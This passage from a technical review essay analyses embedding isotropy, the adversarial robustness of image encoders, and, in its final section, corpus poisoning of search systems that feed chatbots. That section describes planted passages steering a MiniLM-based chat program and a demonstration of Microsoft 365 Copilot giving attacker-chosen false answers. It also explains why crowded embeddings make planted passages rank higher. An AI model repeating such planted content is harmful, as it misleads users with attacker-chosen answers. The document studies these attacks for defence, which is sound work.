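The conflict depends on how many classes there are. If $K$ equally large classes each shrink to a point, and the points are equally far apart, they fill $K-1$ dimensions evenly and

$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

In 768 dimensions, this value is 0 for two classes, 0.004 for five and 0.13 for a hundred. Seven of the nine I-STAR tasks are classification tasks with two to five classes, so tight clusters on those tasks require very uneven vectors.

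Mickus and Attieh also trained embeddings directly, as free points, to fit class labels. On every dataset they tried, IsoScore fell as the clusters sharpened. But they didn't test the result on new examples, so this shows only that fitting labels makes embeddings uneven. They note that enforcing isotropy might even help by keeping embeddings from becoming tied to one set of classes.

More recently, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, including Rudman and Eickhoff, gave multiple-choice questions to five large language models and measured the vector at the last token in every layer (*Isotropy Cliffs*, 2026). IsoScore rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply, and at the same point the vectors clustered by answer. In Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from a layer jumped from 33% to 96% between layers 23 and 24 on one set of questions. Across all five models, a steeper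 drop went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.84).

Much of this correlation could arise because higher accuracy lowers isotropy, rather than the reverse. A model that answers correctly will separate the questions by answer letter, and having only a few clusters makes the vectors uneven. Coskun and colleagues therefore also raised isotropy in the layer just after the drop, and accuracy fell significantly. This shows that the later layers depend on the clusters, which isn't very surprising. Changes in intrinsic dimension barely correlated with accuracy (0.03), which weakens the other part of the explanation for I-STAR.

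### The same penalty in a contrastive encoder

Lanza, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning*, added the IsoScore\* penalty to supervised contrastive training, in which all images of the same class form positive pairs. When all classes were available from the start, the penalty made a negligible difference to accuracy and isotropy, though they did not report the figures.

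They then tried continual learning, in which the classes arrive in stages and the encoder must learn new ones without forgetting the old. Their base method keeps a small store of old images and also trains the encoder to preserve its earlier similarities. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, with IsoScore in brackets, for different penalty weights:

| Data | Stages | No penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
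| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84.27% (0.023) | 81.03% (0.020) | 84.33% (0.020) | 84.19% (0.021) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 77.22% (0.022) | 75.52% (0.023) | 76.34% (0.023) | 77.95% (0.023) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 70.64% (0.023) | 14.74% (0.969) | 25.90% (0.664) | 31.43% (0.875) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 56.37% (0.135) | 42.47% (0.149) | 56.66% (0.164) | 57.07% (0.197) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 48.96% (0.112) | 49.14% (0.120) | 48.52% (0.128) | 48.62% (0.144) |
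| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 42.66% (0.084) | 42.33% (0.088) | 41.80% (0.092) | 42.42% (0.100) |

Lanza and colleagues conclude that enforcing isotropy can harm continual learning. The clearest case is CIFAR-10 learned in five stages, where the embeddings became almost perfectly isotropic and accuracy fell close to the 10% expected from guessing. The encoder seems to have scattered its inputs without regard to their content, as with Wang and Isola's uniformity loss alone. At a weight of 1, the IsoScore had a standard deviation of 0.53 across runs, so probably only some runs failed this way.

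On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised isotropy moderately, and most accuracy differences were under one point, comparable to the variation between runs. The exception is 42.47%, which looks more like an error than an effect of the penalty, because accuracy was slightly above the baseline at both larger weights. The penalty barely changed the IsoScore in the first two rows, so they provide little evidence about the effect of isotropy.

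Lanza and colleagues were also puzzled that encoders trained on CIFAR-10 were less isotropic than those trained on CIFAR-100 but much more accurate. The number of classes probably explains this. Tight, equally spaced clusters in the network's 512-dimensional output would have an IsoScore of 0.016 with ten classes and 0.19 with a hundred, whatever the accuracy.

### ORION and the size of the dose

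Chakraborty and colleagues provide a better test of how much evenness is useful. Their method, ORION, adapts CLIP to an image classification task using only the names of the classes. CLIP classifies without training images (zero-shot) by embedding each class name and assigning an image to the name with the highest cosine. ORION fine-tunes the text encoder with the loss

$$\|X-V\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|XX^\top-I\|_F^2$$

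The rows of $X$ are the new embeddings of the class names, and the rows of $V$ are the original ones, averaged over several phrasings such as "a photo of a cat". The first term keeps each new embedding near the original. For embeddings of length 1, the second term is the sum of squared cosines between different names, much like the penalty in EmbeddingGemma. CLIP was trained contrastively, but this fine-tuning isn't contrastive.

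Average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets changed with the penalty's weight as follows:

| Weight of the orthogonality penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.4% |
| Moderate | 66.5% |
| 10 times the moderate weight | 66.1% |
| 10,000 times the moderate weight | 64.7% |

The best setting added 1.1 points, and the extreme one lost 0.7. Plain CLIP with a single phrasing scored 63.7%, so fine-tuning towards the averaged phrasings accounts for more of ORION's total gain than orthogonality does. A third of that gain came from one dataset, EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures with similar class names, such as two kinds of farmland.

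Forcing the names to be exactly orthogonal hurt accuracy much more. In a separate comparison using MTA, a method that adapts CLIP's predictions to the test images, average accuracy was 65.9% with the original names, 67.5% with ORION and 61.2% with exact orthogonality. On a set of flower species, exact orthogonality lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 57.1%.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to exact orthogonality treating all classes as equally unrelated, which discards real similarities. Accuracy could also fall because an extreme penalty overwhelms the term that keeps the class names' embeddings in place. The image encoder stays frozen, so a class name is useful only while its embedding lies near the images of that class. This could lower accuracy even if orthogonal names were harmless in themselves.

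### Why classification and search need different numbers of directions

A linear classifier for $K$ classes compares $K$ scores, and the differences between them depend on at most $K-1$ directions of the embedding space. Variation in any other direction can't help it, and with few labels it does harm. Suppose two classes have means at plus and minus 2 on one axis of a 768-dimensional space, with variance 1 along that axis within each class. Someone labels ten examples per class, averages them, and assigns each new input to the nearer average. The result depends on the other 767 axes:

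| Variance on each other axis | IsoScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | about 73% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | about 97% |

In the first row, small errors in the two averages add up over hundreds of irrelevant axes and outweigh the signal on the useful one. With 1,000 labels per class, accuracy in that row also rises to about 97%, so the main benefit of uneven embeddings is that they need fewer labels.

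But this helps only if the classes differ along the strong direction. If they differed along one of the shrunken axes, the second encoder would score barely above 50% with ten labels per class. Balestriero and LeCun argue for isotropy because of this risk.

Search requires telling individual documents apart, not just a few classes. Suppose the right document has a cosine of 0.6 with a query, and the embeddings of a million unrelated documents are spread evenly over $k$ dimensions. With $k=20$, about 2,000 of them would rank above the right document by chance. With $k=100$, probably none would. A search encoder therefore benefits from spreading its embeddings over many dimensions, although it may not need all of its thousands.

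Real encoders follow this pattern. The effect of instructions that Tsukagoshi and Sasano found in gte-Qwen2 also appears, to varying degrees, in four other contrastive encoders that take instructions or prefixes. The last two columns convert the IsoScores into the number of dimensions in use:

| Encoder | IsoScore, classification | IsoScore, search queries | Dimensions, classification | Dimensions, search queries |
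|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 0.005 | 0.078 | 20 | 280 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.006 | 0.076 | 24 | 313 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 0.008 | 0.112 | 33 | 458 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 0.019 | 0.175 | 21 | 180 |
| Nomic | 0.156 | 0.211 | 120 | 163 |

Four of the five models use roughly 20 to 30 dimensions for classification and at least 180 for search queries. Their embeddings can also be shortened further for classification than for search. When cut to their first 8 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-Embedding-2 embeddings lost very little classification accuracy, but on search gte-Qwen2 had already lost 1.5 points at 512 dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano conclude that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task. Their study doesn't vary isotropy while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show that the unevenness itself improves classification.

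The difference between tasks also helps explain why whitening improved sentence similarity even though I-STAR worked best with less isotropy. I-STAR's STS-B task uses the same human similarity ratings as the whitening experiments, and a negative $\lambda$ was best there too. But I-STAR fine-tuned the model to predict the rating, while the whitening experiments compared two embeddings by cosine, with no trained layer in between.

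### How much depends on the measure

A common reply to negative results is that they used the wrong measure of isotropy. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) makes a good case for this with older word vectors, which give each word a single fixed embedding. Average cosine and IsoScore usually count every word in the vocabulary once, even though "the" is more than a million times as common as "isotropy" in English text. Yokoi and colleagues weighted each word by its frequency when computing the mean and covariance. Their measure had a correlation of 0.83 with STS-B performance, compared with 0.04 for average cosine.

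The weighting also changed whether whitening helped. Ordinary whitening lowered the STS-B score of the word2vec vectors from 57.0 to 56.0, while the weighted version raised it to 66.5. But this doesn't overturn the I-STAR result, because Rudman and Eickhoff computed their isotropy score from words in running text, where common words already count more.

Results conflict even among studies that use IsoScore, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) cites work on supervised speech encoders in which a higher IsoScore went with much better discrimination between spoken words. That task is closer to search than to classification with a few labels, so the type of task may explain the disagreement better than the measure does.

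Across separately trained models, a correlation between isotropy and accuracy may also come from training settings that affect both. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with different settings and measured how evenly the singular values of their output matrices were distributed. The best models often had fairly even values, but neither evenness nor the other geometric measures reliably predicted performance. Larger batches made the values more even without always improving the model. The I-STAR experiments largely avoid the influence of other training settings by varying the penalty on the same starting model.

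The cause of the crowding can also matter. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) joined sentences into longer texts and checked whether an encoder still found the same neighbours for a sentence. Repeating one sentence crowded the embeddings mildly and did little harm to search. Joining different sentences did much more harm, but it also crowded the embeddings strongly, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the cause from that of the amount of crowding. A plausible explanation is that averaging ten unrelated sentences into one embedding loses much of what distinguished each one, and spreading such embeddings apart afterwards wouldn't restore that information.

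## Contrastive image encoders under small adversarial changes

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, tested image encoders with adversarial perturbations, which the papers on the uniformity loss, W-MSE and LeJEPA did not. They concluded that contrastive training without labels makes image encoders easier to fool because it spreads their embeddings evenly. If they are right, isotropy has a drawback that can't be detected by measuring accuracy on ordinary images. Later work supports some of their measurements but gives less support to their explanation.

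### From same-class negatives to fragile classifiers

The argument has three premises:

1. Without labels, a contrastive loss treats every other image as a negative, including images of the same class (false negatives). Pushing all of them apart spreads single images evenly over the sphere.
2. When single images are evenly spread, classes are weakly separated. Two images of different classes are then hardly farther apart than two images of the same class.
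3. Weak separation leaves many images close to a boundary between classes, so a small change can push them across it.

Supervised contrastive training avoids the problem at its source, because it spreads out the classes and lets each one form a tight cluster.

Gupta and colleagues rely on Wang and Isola's theorem for the effect of false negatives. Their own argument about class separation compares an area with a distance, so it is only a sketch, but its conclusion is correct in high dimensions. If ten classes each filled a separate tenth of the sphere in 128 dimensions, images of different classes would be only about 1% farther apart, on average, than images of the same class. They do not derive the claim that weak separation causes fragility, but write that it "follows intuitively" from the definition of adversarial examples.

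### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-50, in three ways for 1,000 epochs each, with nearly identical image distortions, and averaged five runs. They attacked the results with FGSM, which changes every pixel in a single step, and with AutoAttack, a much stronger combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
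|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, with labels | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
| Contrastive, without labels (SimCLR) | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |

The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within classes for the contrastive encoder trained with labels, and 1.19 times for the one trained without them. Both findings fit the argument. Supervised training also produced the more robust encoder in video. TCLR, an unsupervised contrastive encoder, was more accurate than a supervised one on ordinary clips (75.5% versus 59.4%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (4.0% versus 12.6%).

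On CIFAR-100, SimCLR again did worst under AutoAttack, scoring 8.7%. But the contrastive encoder trained with labels, whose loss is designed to produce tight clusters, scored 11.9%, below the ordinary classifier's 13.6%.

For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues used publicly available encoders. PGD, the additional attack in this table, repeats small FGSM-like steps:

| Network and training | Negative pairs | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
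|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | – | 76.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | yes | 69.0% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | no | 75.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | no | 74.6% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| ViT, supervised | – | 81.1% | 59.6% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| ViT, MoCoV3 | yes | 76.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| ViT, DINO | no | 78.0% | 58.0% | 14.1% | 51.5% |

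DINO works much like BYOL, and neither has false negatives. BYOL was slightly more robust than the supervised ResNet, which supports the argument. DINO beat MoCoV3 in every column. However, it beat the supervised ViT only under AutoAttack, and at 1/255 it was about half as accurate as that ViT.

SwAV sorts images into clusters that must be equal in size, without using negative pairs. Gupta and colleagues count it among the methods that spread embeddings evenly. Under PGD it was nearly as fragile as SimCLR, but under AutoAttack it came closer to the supervised encoder. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, its accuracy dropped 12% more than the supervised encoder's, while SimCLR's dropped 33% more. If false negatives were the whole cause, SwAV should have done well on all these tests, since it has no negative pairs.

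A change of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. At a full step, every ResNet in the table is below 2%. The table therefore compares the encoders' sensitivity, but none of the ResNets would withstand a realistic attack.

### Removing false negatives, and training on attacked images

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from a change to SimCLR that uses no labels. Gupta and colleagues stopped it from pushing apart images whose embeddings are already very similar, since those images probably belong to the same class. The similarity threshold starts at 0.99, because early embeddings are unreliable, and falls to 0.7 during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing just over half the gap to contrastive training with labels. Accuracy without an attack also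 rose, from 92.7% to 93.5%.

In the same tests, two earlier methods for handling false negatives raised ordinary accuracy further, to 94.9% and 95.1%, but raised accuracy under attack only to 14.7% and 15.1%. This complicates the result, because better grouping by class should raise both if the argument is right. The main results also don't include the class separation or uniformity of the modified encoders, so it isn't clear that the intervention worked by making the embeddings less even.

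Adversarial training has a much larger effect. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced a version that needs no labels, called RoCL. An ordinary attack looks for a change that produces the wrong class. Theirs looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the encoder confuse one image with other images, by maximising the contrastive loss. Training then minimises that worst case:

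$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{contrastive}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x),\;\text{negatives}\big)\Big]$$

Here $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ are two distorted versions of the image $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights. In practice, the attacked version is used as an additional positive alongside $t'(x)$, so the encoder learns to give an image and its attacked version similar embeddings. Other images still serve as negatives. ACL (Adversarial Contrastive Learning), also from 2020, includes attacked images in contrastive training.

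Gupta and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, eight times the size of the earlier AutoAttack test, and then added their removal of false negatives:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive, without labels | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoCL | 86.0% | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| RoCL, false negatives removed | 87.9% | 45.9% | 43.1% |
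| ACL | 86.2% | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| ACL, false negatives removed | 87.9% | 42.5% | 41.3% |

At this attack size, supervised and contrastive encoders no longer differ in robustness, because both fail on every image. RoCL raises accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 43.6% but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 6.7 points. Removing false negatives is useful but contributes little of the robustness. It adds 2.3 points under PGD and recovers 1.9 of the 6.7 points lost on ordinary images.

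### How much false negatives matter

On CIFAR-10, about one negative in ten belongs to the same class, compared with one in a thousand on ImageNet. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much this changes the loss. They compared a standard contrastive loss with a version that leaves out same-class negatives, and proved that for $C$ equally large classes the two differ by at most

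$$\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big)$$

This bound is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand, which suggests that false negatives matter much less on ImageNet. But the loss in the theorem has no temperature, which is equivalent to $\tau=1$. Repeating the proof with a temperature replaces $e^2$ with $e^{2/\tau}$, and at $\tau=0.2$ the bound for a thousand classes is 3.1. That is too loose to rule out a large effect, which is possible because a low temperature concentrates the push on the most similar negatives, and those are often of the same class.

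A small difference in the loss can also come with a large difference in the embeddings. Luthra and colleagues proved that if the encoder can place images freely in enough dimensions, the loss without same-class negatives is lowest when every class shrinks to a single point, even though that loss never pulls two images of a class together. In their experiments on mini-ImageNet, leaving out same-class negatives gave visibly tighter clusters. So false negatives seem to weaken class separation, as Gupta and colleagues assumed.

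The robustness results only partly follow the number of classes. The gap between contrastive training with and without labels shrinks from 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.2 on CIFAR-100, as expected. But on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, SimCLR lost 94% of its accuracy under AutoAttack and the supervised ResNet lost 79%. Those two encoders were trained with different recipes, and false negatives may explain little of that gap.

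### Labels and uniformity change together

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the encoder with the more evenly spread embeddings was also trained without labels. Labels form clusters, but they also train the encoder to ignore some details. A cleaner test would keep the labels and change only the uniformity.

Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*. They added a term that rewards uniformity to the supervised training of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the encoder became more robust to corrupted images. The argument about class separation would suggest the opposite, but their corruptions, such as changed brightness and shuffled patches, aren't chosen to fool a particular model.

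The evidence conflicts even for corruptions. Zhong and colleagues found contrastive encoders generally more robust than supervised ones. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reports the reverse on CIFAR-10, where both kinds of encoder were trained with the same image distortions. SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40% as corruptions such as fog and frost became more severe, while the supervised model's stayed fairly stable. The two studies used different kinds of corruption, which may explain the conflict. Neither settles how uniformity affects robustness to adversarial attacks.

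### Tight clusters can be fragile

The weakest premise is that separating classes better makes an encoder more robust. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on supervised networks trained until each class had nearly shrunk to a point and the classes were as far apart as possible. Small attacks could still reduce accuracy to zero. When an attack targeted a particular class, the image's embedding moved almost exactly to that class's cluster. Adversarially trained networks had looser clusters, but those clusters remained intact under attack.

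Suppose all pictures of cats lie at −1 on a line and all pictures of dogs at +1. One encoder switches from the cat embedding to the dog embedding at 0, and another switches at 0.99. The two encoders give identical embeddings for every real picture, so their class separation, average cosine and IsoScore are the same. But shifting a dog picture by about 0.01 toward the cats makes the second encoder mistake it for a cat, while the first requires a shift of about 1. No measure of evenness on ordinary images can detect this difference, because robustness depends on how embeddings change between those images.

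Distance in the embedding space is not a good guide, because encoders differ in how far their embeddings move in response to the same change in the input. Adversarial training works by reducing that movement.

### Newer comparisons of self-supervised encoders

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one under a wide range of attacks. These included universal perturbations, which apply one fixed pattern to every image. All the encoders in this table are ResNet-50 networks, tested on ImageNet:

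| Encoder | Negative pairs | Ordinary accuracy | Average over attacks | FGSM, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | – | 76.1% | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| SimCLR | yes | 68.9% | 32.1% | 24.3% |
| MoCoV3 | yes | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| BYOL | no | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.4% |
| DINO | no | 75.3% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| SwAV | no | 75.3% | 32.6% | 24.7% |
| Barlow Twins | no | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.4% |
| VICReg | no | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.4% |

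Negative pairs don't separate the robust encoders from the fragile ones. MoCoV3 has them and does best, while DINO and SwAV do without them and are among the worst. Barlow Twins and VICReg matter most for isotropy, because their losses push directly towards an even covariance, and both were more robust than the supervised encoder. (Those losses act on the projection head's output, so the embeddings under attack may be less even.)

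Çağatan and colleagues say their findings contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, but the two papers' FGSM results for SimCLR and BYOL are practically identical. The papers differ mainly in the range of attacks and the encoders they tested. For example, MoCoV3 lost 46% of its accuracy as a ResNet and 61% as a vision transformer, and Gupta and colleagues had tested only the transformer.

Within the MoCo family, the average accuracy loss fell from 71% in the first version to 52% in the second and 46% in MoCoV3, although all three use InfoNCE with negatives. Çağatan and colleagues credit most of the early improvement to a better projection head. They also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relation to robustness.

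In their tests with linear probes on CIFAR-10, however, the supervised encoder lost 53% of its accuracy under FGSM and the self-supervised ones lost 58% to 79%, so self-supervised encoders are not always more robust. The ranking depends on the data and the attack, which makes it hard to argue that isotropy generally helps or hurts robustness.

### CLIP is uneven and still easy to fool

CLIP is a contrastive encoder whose embeddings are far from evenly spread. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) cites evidence that it has both a modality gap and strong anisotropy. Yet attacks of 1/255 reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 0.0%, which suggests that an even spread is not the main cause of fragility. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) found that even small FGSM attacks clearly shift CLIP's embeddings, and uses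 such shifts to detect attacks.

Encoders trained without a contrastive loss also fail under small adversarial changes. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable", even to attacks that only move its embeddings and aren't designed for a particular task.

Closing CLIP's modality gap does help with disturbances that aren't adversarial. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) shifted the text embeddings towards the mean of the image embeddings, in a direction at right angles to all differences between texts. Ordinary accuracy stayed the same, and predictions became more stable when they added random noise to the text embeddings or rounded the embeddings to fewer values. The shift reduces the effect of noise because it brings images and texts closer together, and noise changes the squared distance between them less when they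 are closer.

This can't protect against an altered image, though. Let $y$ be an image's embedding, $x_1$ and $x_2$ those of two class names, and $v$ the shift. The classifier compares two squared distances, and the shift changes their difference by

$$2\,v\cdot(x_1-x_2)=0$$

This holds for every $y$, including the embedding of an attacked image, so an attack that worked before the shift still works afterwards. The theorem from Chowers and colleagues implies the same result, though they did not test attacks on images.

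### LORE

Current methods for making such encoders robust train on attacks directly. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, fine-tune CLIP's image encoder without labels or an isotropy target. Their starting point is FARE, a 2024 method that trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gave the unaltered one. With strong attacks, FARE makes training unstable and costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. LORE therefore adds a constraint on unaltered images:

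$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_x\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

With $\rho=0.1$, for instance, an unaltered image's embedding may move by at most 32% of its original length. A small second network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image, so the constraint holds only approximately. Raising $\rho$ increases robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

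On ImageNet, with a CLIP vision transformer:

| Encoder | Ordinary accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 24.1% | 10.7% |
| LORE, trained at 1/255 | 57.4% | 32.9% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.1% | 41.8% | 32.6% | 17.8% |

LORE trained at 4/255 beats FARE in every column. It gains this robustness while keeping the embeddings of ordinary images near their original positions, so there is little reason to think that CLIP's overall spread had to change. The method also works on DINOv2, where a mid-sized version trained at 4/255 scored 80.2% on ordinary ImageNet images and 73.5% under adversarial changes of 1/255.

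The gains carry over unevenly to other data. Across 13 other datasets, the CLIP encoder trained at 4/255 averaged 42.2% accuracy under attack at 1/255, compared with zero for the original, but its average ordinary accuracy fell from 64.0% to 50.2%. On EuroSAT's satellite pictures, ordinary accuracy fell from 46.1% to 17.7%. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, it scored about 50% with and without the attack, which is no better than guessing and so isn't evidence of robustness. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes a loss of ordinary accuracy as a problem with existing robust fine-tuning methods. It also reports that robustness gets worse when an attack targets broad categories such as "mammal".

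## Planted passages in search systems: which encoders are easier to exploit

A passage planted in a search system can affect everyone whose queries retrieve it, whereas an altered image fools an encoder only about that image. Those affected can include users of chatbots that look up documents before answering. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a single document made Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers chosen by the attacker.

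Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, measured how vulnerable nine text encoders are to corpus poisoning. Encoders with crowded embeddings, such as E5, were easier to exploit than evenly spread ones, such as MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore suggest training for isotropy to deter such attacks.

### Nine encoders and ten planted passages

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their tests on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. The attacker had the encoder's weights but couldn't read the collection. In the main test, the attacker targeted queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, and knew half of the available ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages and counted how many of the other queries returned at least one planted passage in the top ten results. In a harder test, they planted 100 passages aimed at queries on any subject.

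Five of the nine encoders rank passages by cosine similarity, and the geometric analysis concentrates on these:

| Encoder | Cosine between a query and an unrelated text | Success on one concept, 10 passages | Success on mixed queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 37.9% | 0.9% |
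| aMPNet | 0.001 | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The attack succeeded about twice as often on E5 as on MiniLM when it targeted one concept, and ten times as often on mixed queries. But when the attacker knew the exact query, the planted passage ranked first every time on all nine encoders.

MiniLM's even spread also didn't make it safe in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, a chat program that uses MiniLM for search by default, and added ten passages from the earlier test. They then asked 20 questions about Harry. At least one planted passage reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the chatbot's answers turned negative towards him.

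### What a shared direction gives an attacker

The fixed-offset encoder from the first section shows how crowding could help. Each of its embeddings has the form $\sqrt{0.8}\,e+\sqrt{0.2}\,w$, where $e$ is the same for every text and $w$ depends on the content. Suppose a relevant passage matches half of the query's own part, so that $w\cdot w'=0.5$. These are the cosines with a query:

| Vector | With the shared component | Without it |
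|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | 0.8 | 0 |
| Relevant passage | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Planted vector | $\sqrt{0.8}$ = 0.894 | 0.1 |

With the shared component, the planted vector is $e$. It has a cosine of 0.894 with every possible query, so it ranks above all unrelated passages and just below the relevant one. Without the shared component, the highest cosine one vector can have with 100 mutually orthogonal queries at once is 0.1. In 768 dimensions, about 25,000 of 8.8 million unrelated passages would score higher than that by chance.

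A planted passage can change the order of search results by containing more of the shared component than ordinary passages do. The first section described this offset as harmless to search because ordinary passages all contain the same amount of the shared component, which leaves their order unchanged.

Both of the planted vector's scores follow from one rule. For $n$ queries $q_i$ with mean $m$, any vector $v$ of length 1 satisfies

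$$\frac1n\sum_i v\cdot q_i=v\cdot m\le\|m\|$$

so the length of the queries' mean limits how well one vector can match them on average. For a single query this length is 1 in every encoder, which fits the finding that attacks on a known query always worked. Queries about Harry Potter share a topic, so their mean is fairly long even in MiniLM. Queries on mixed subjects share little except the offset, and they are where E5 and MiniLM differed most.

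Ren and colleagues measured the length of the mean embedding for several encoders, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. If the mean has length $\ell$, a planted vector pointing along it has an average cosine of $\ell$ with the texts. In the simple model, a passage that matches a fraction $s$ of the query's own part scores $\ell^2+(1-\ell^2)s$, so it outranks the planted vector only if $s>\ell/(1+\ell)$. The last column below assumes that the rest of each embedding spreads evenly over 130 dimensions, about the number Parupudi measured for contrastive encoders.

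| Encoder | Length of the mean | Match needed to outrank the planted vector | Unrelated passages above it by chance, out of 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.43 | about 1 |
| bge-base | 0.59 | 0.37 | about 60 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.16 | about 300,000 |

This calculation overstates the danger. On most encoders, a single planted passage aimed at mixed queries reached the top ten for almost none of them. One reason is that a large collection usually contains many partly relevant passages, which the planted passage must outrank. For a query about the name of a film cowboy's horse, E5 gave the three best genuine passages cosines of 0.89 to 0.91, while a vector along E5's shared direction would score only about $\sqrt{0.685}=0.83$. The offset raises a planted passage's score, but the passage still has to resemble the queries to rank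 highly.

An encoder may also map no text to the shared direction, which would keep an attacker from using it fully. This seems to matter less for attacks on a single concept, where Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages achieved most of the success of ideal vectors placed freely in the embedding space.

### How far the evidence goes

The evidence is a correlation across a few encoders. Over the five in the first table, the rank correlation between crowding and attack success on one concept is 0.7, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The encoders also differ in their training data and the language models they started from. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether crowding causes the vulnerability.

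Arctic is the main exception, since its unrelated texts have a low cosine but it was the easiest of the five to exploit. It may be more crowded than that cosine implies. Ren and colleagues found that the mean embedding of another encoder in Snowflake's Arctic family has a length of 0.76, which implies an average cosine of 0.58 between sentences. Arctic's queries and passages may lie in separate regions that are each crowded, like the images and texts in CLIP. A cosine between a query and a statement would not reflect this crowding. If Arctic ranked second in crowding, the rank correlation would rise to 0.9.

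The other four encoders have a separate weakness because they rank passages by dot product without scaling embeddings to length 1. A planted passage can therefore rank higher by having a very long embedding, whatever its direction. Ten planted passages succeeded on 56% to 100% of concept queries for these encoders. Spreading their embeddings over more directions wouldn't remove this weakness.

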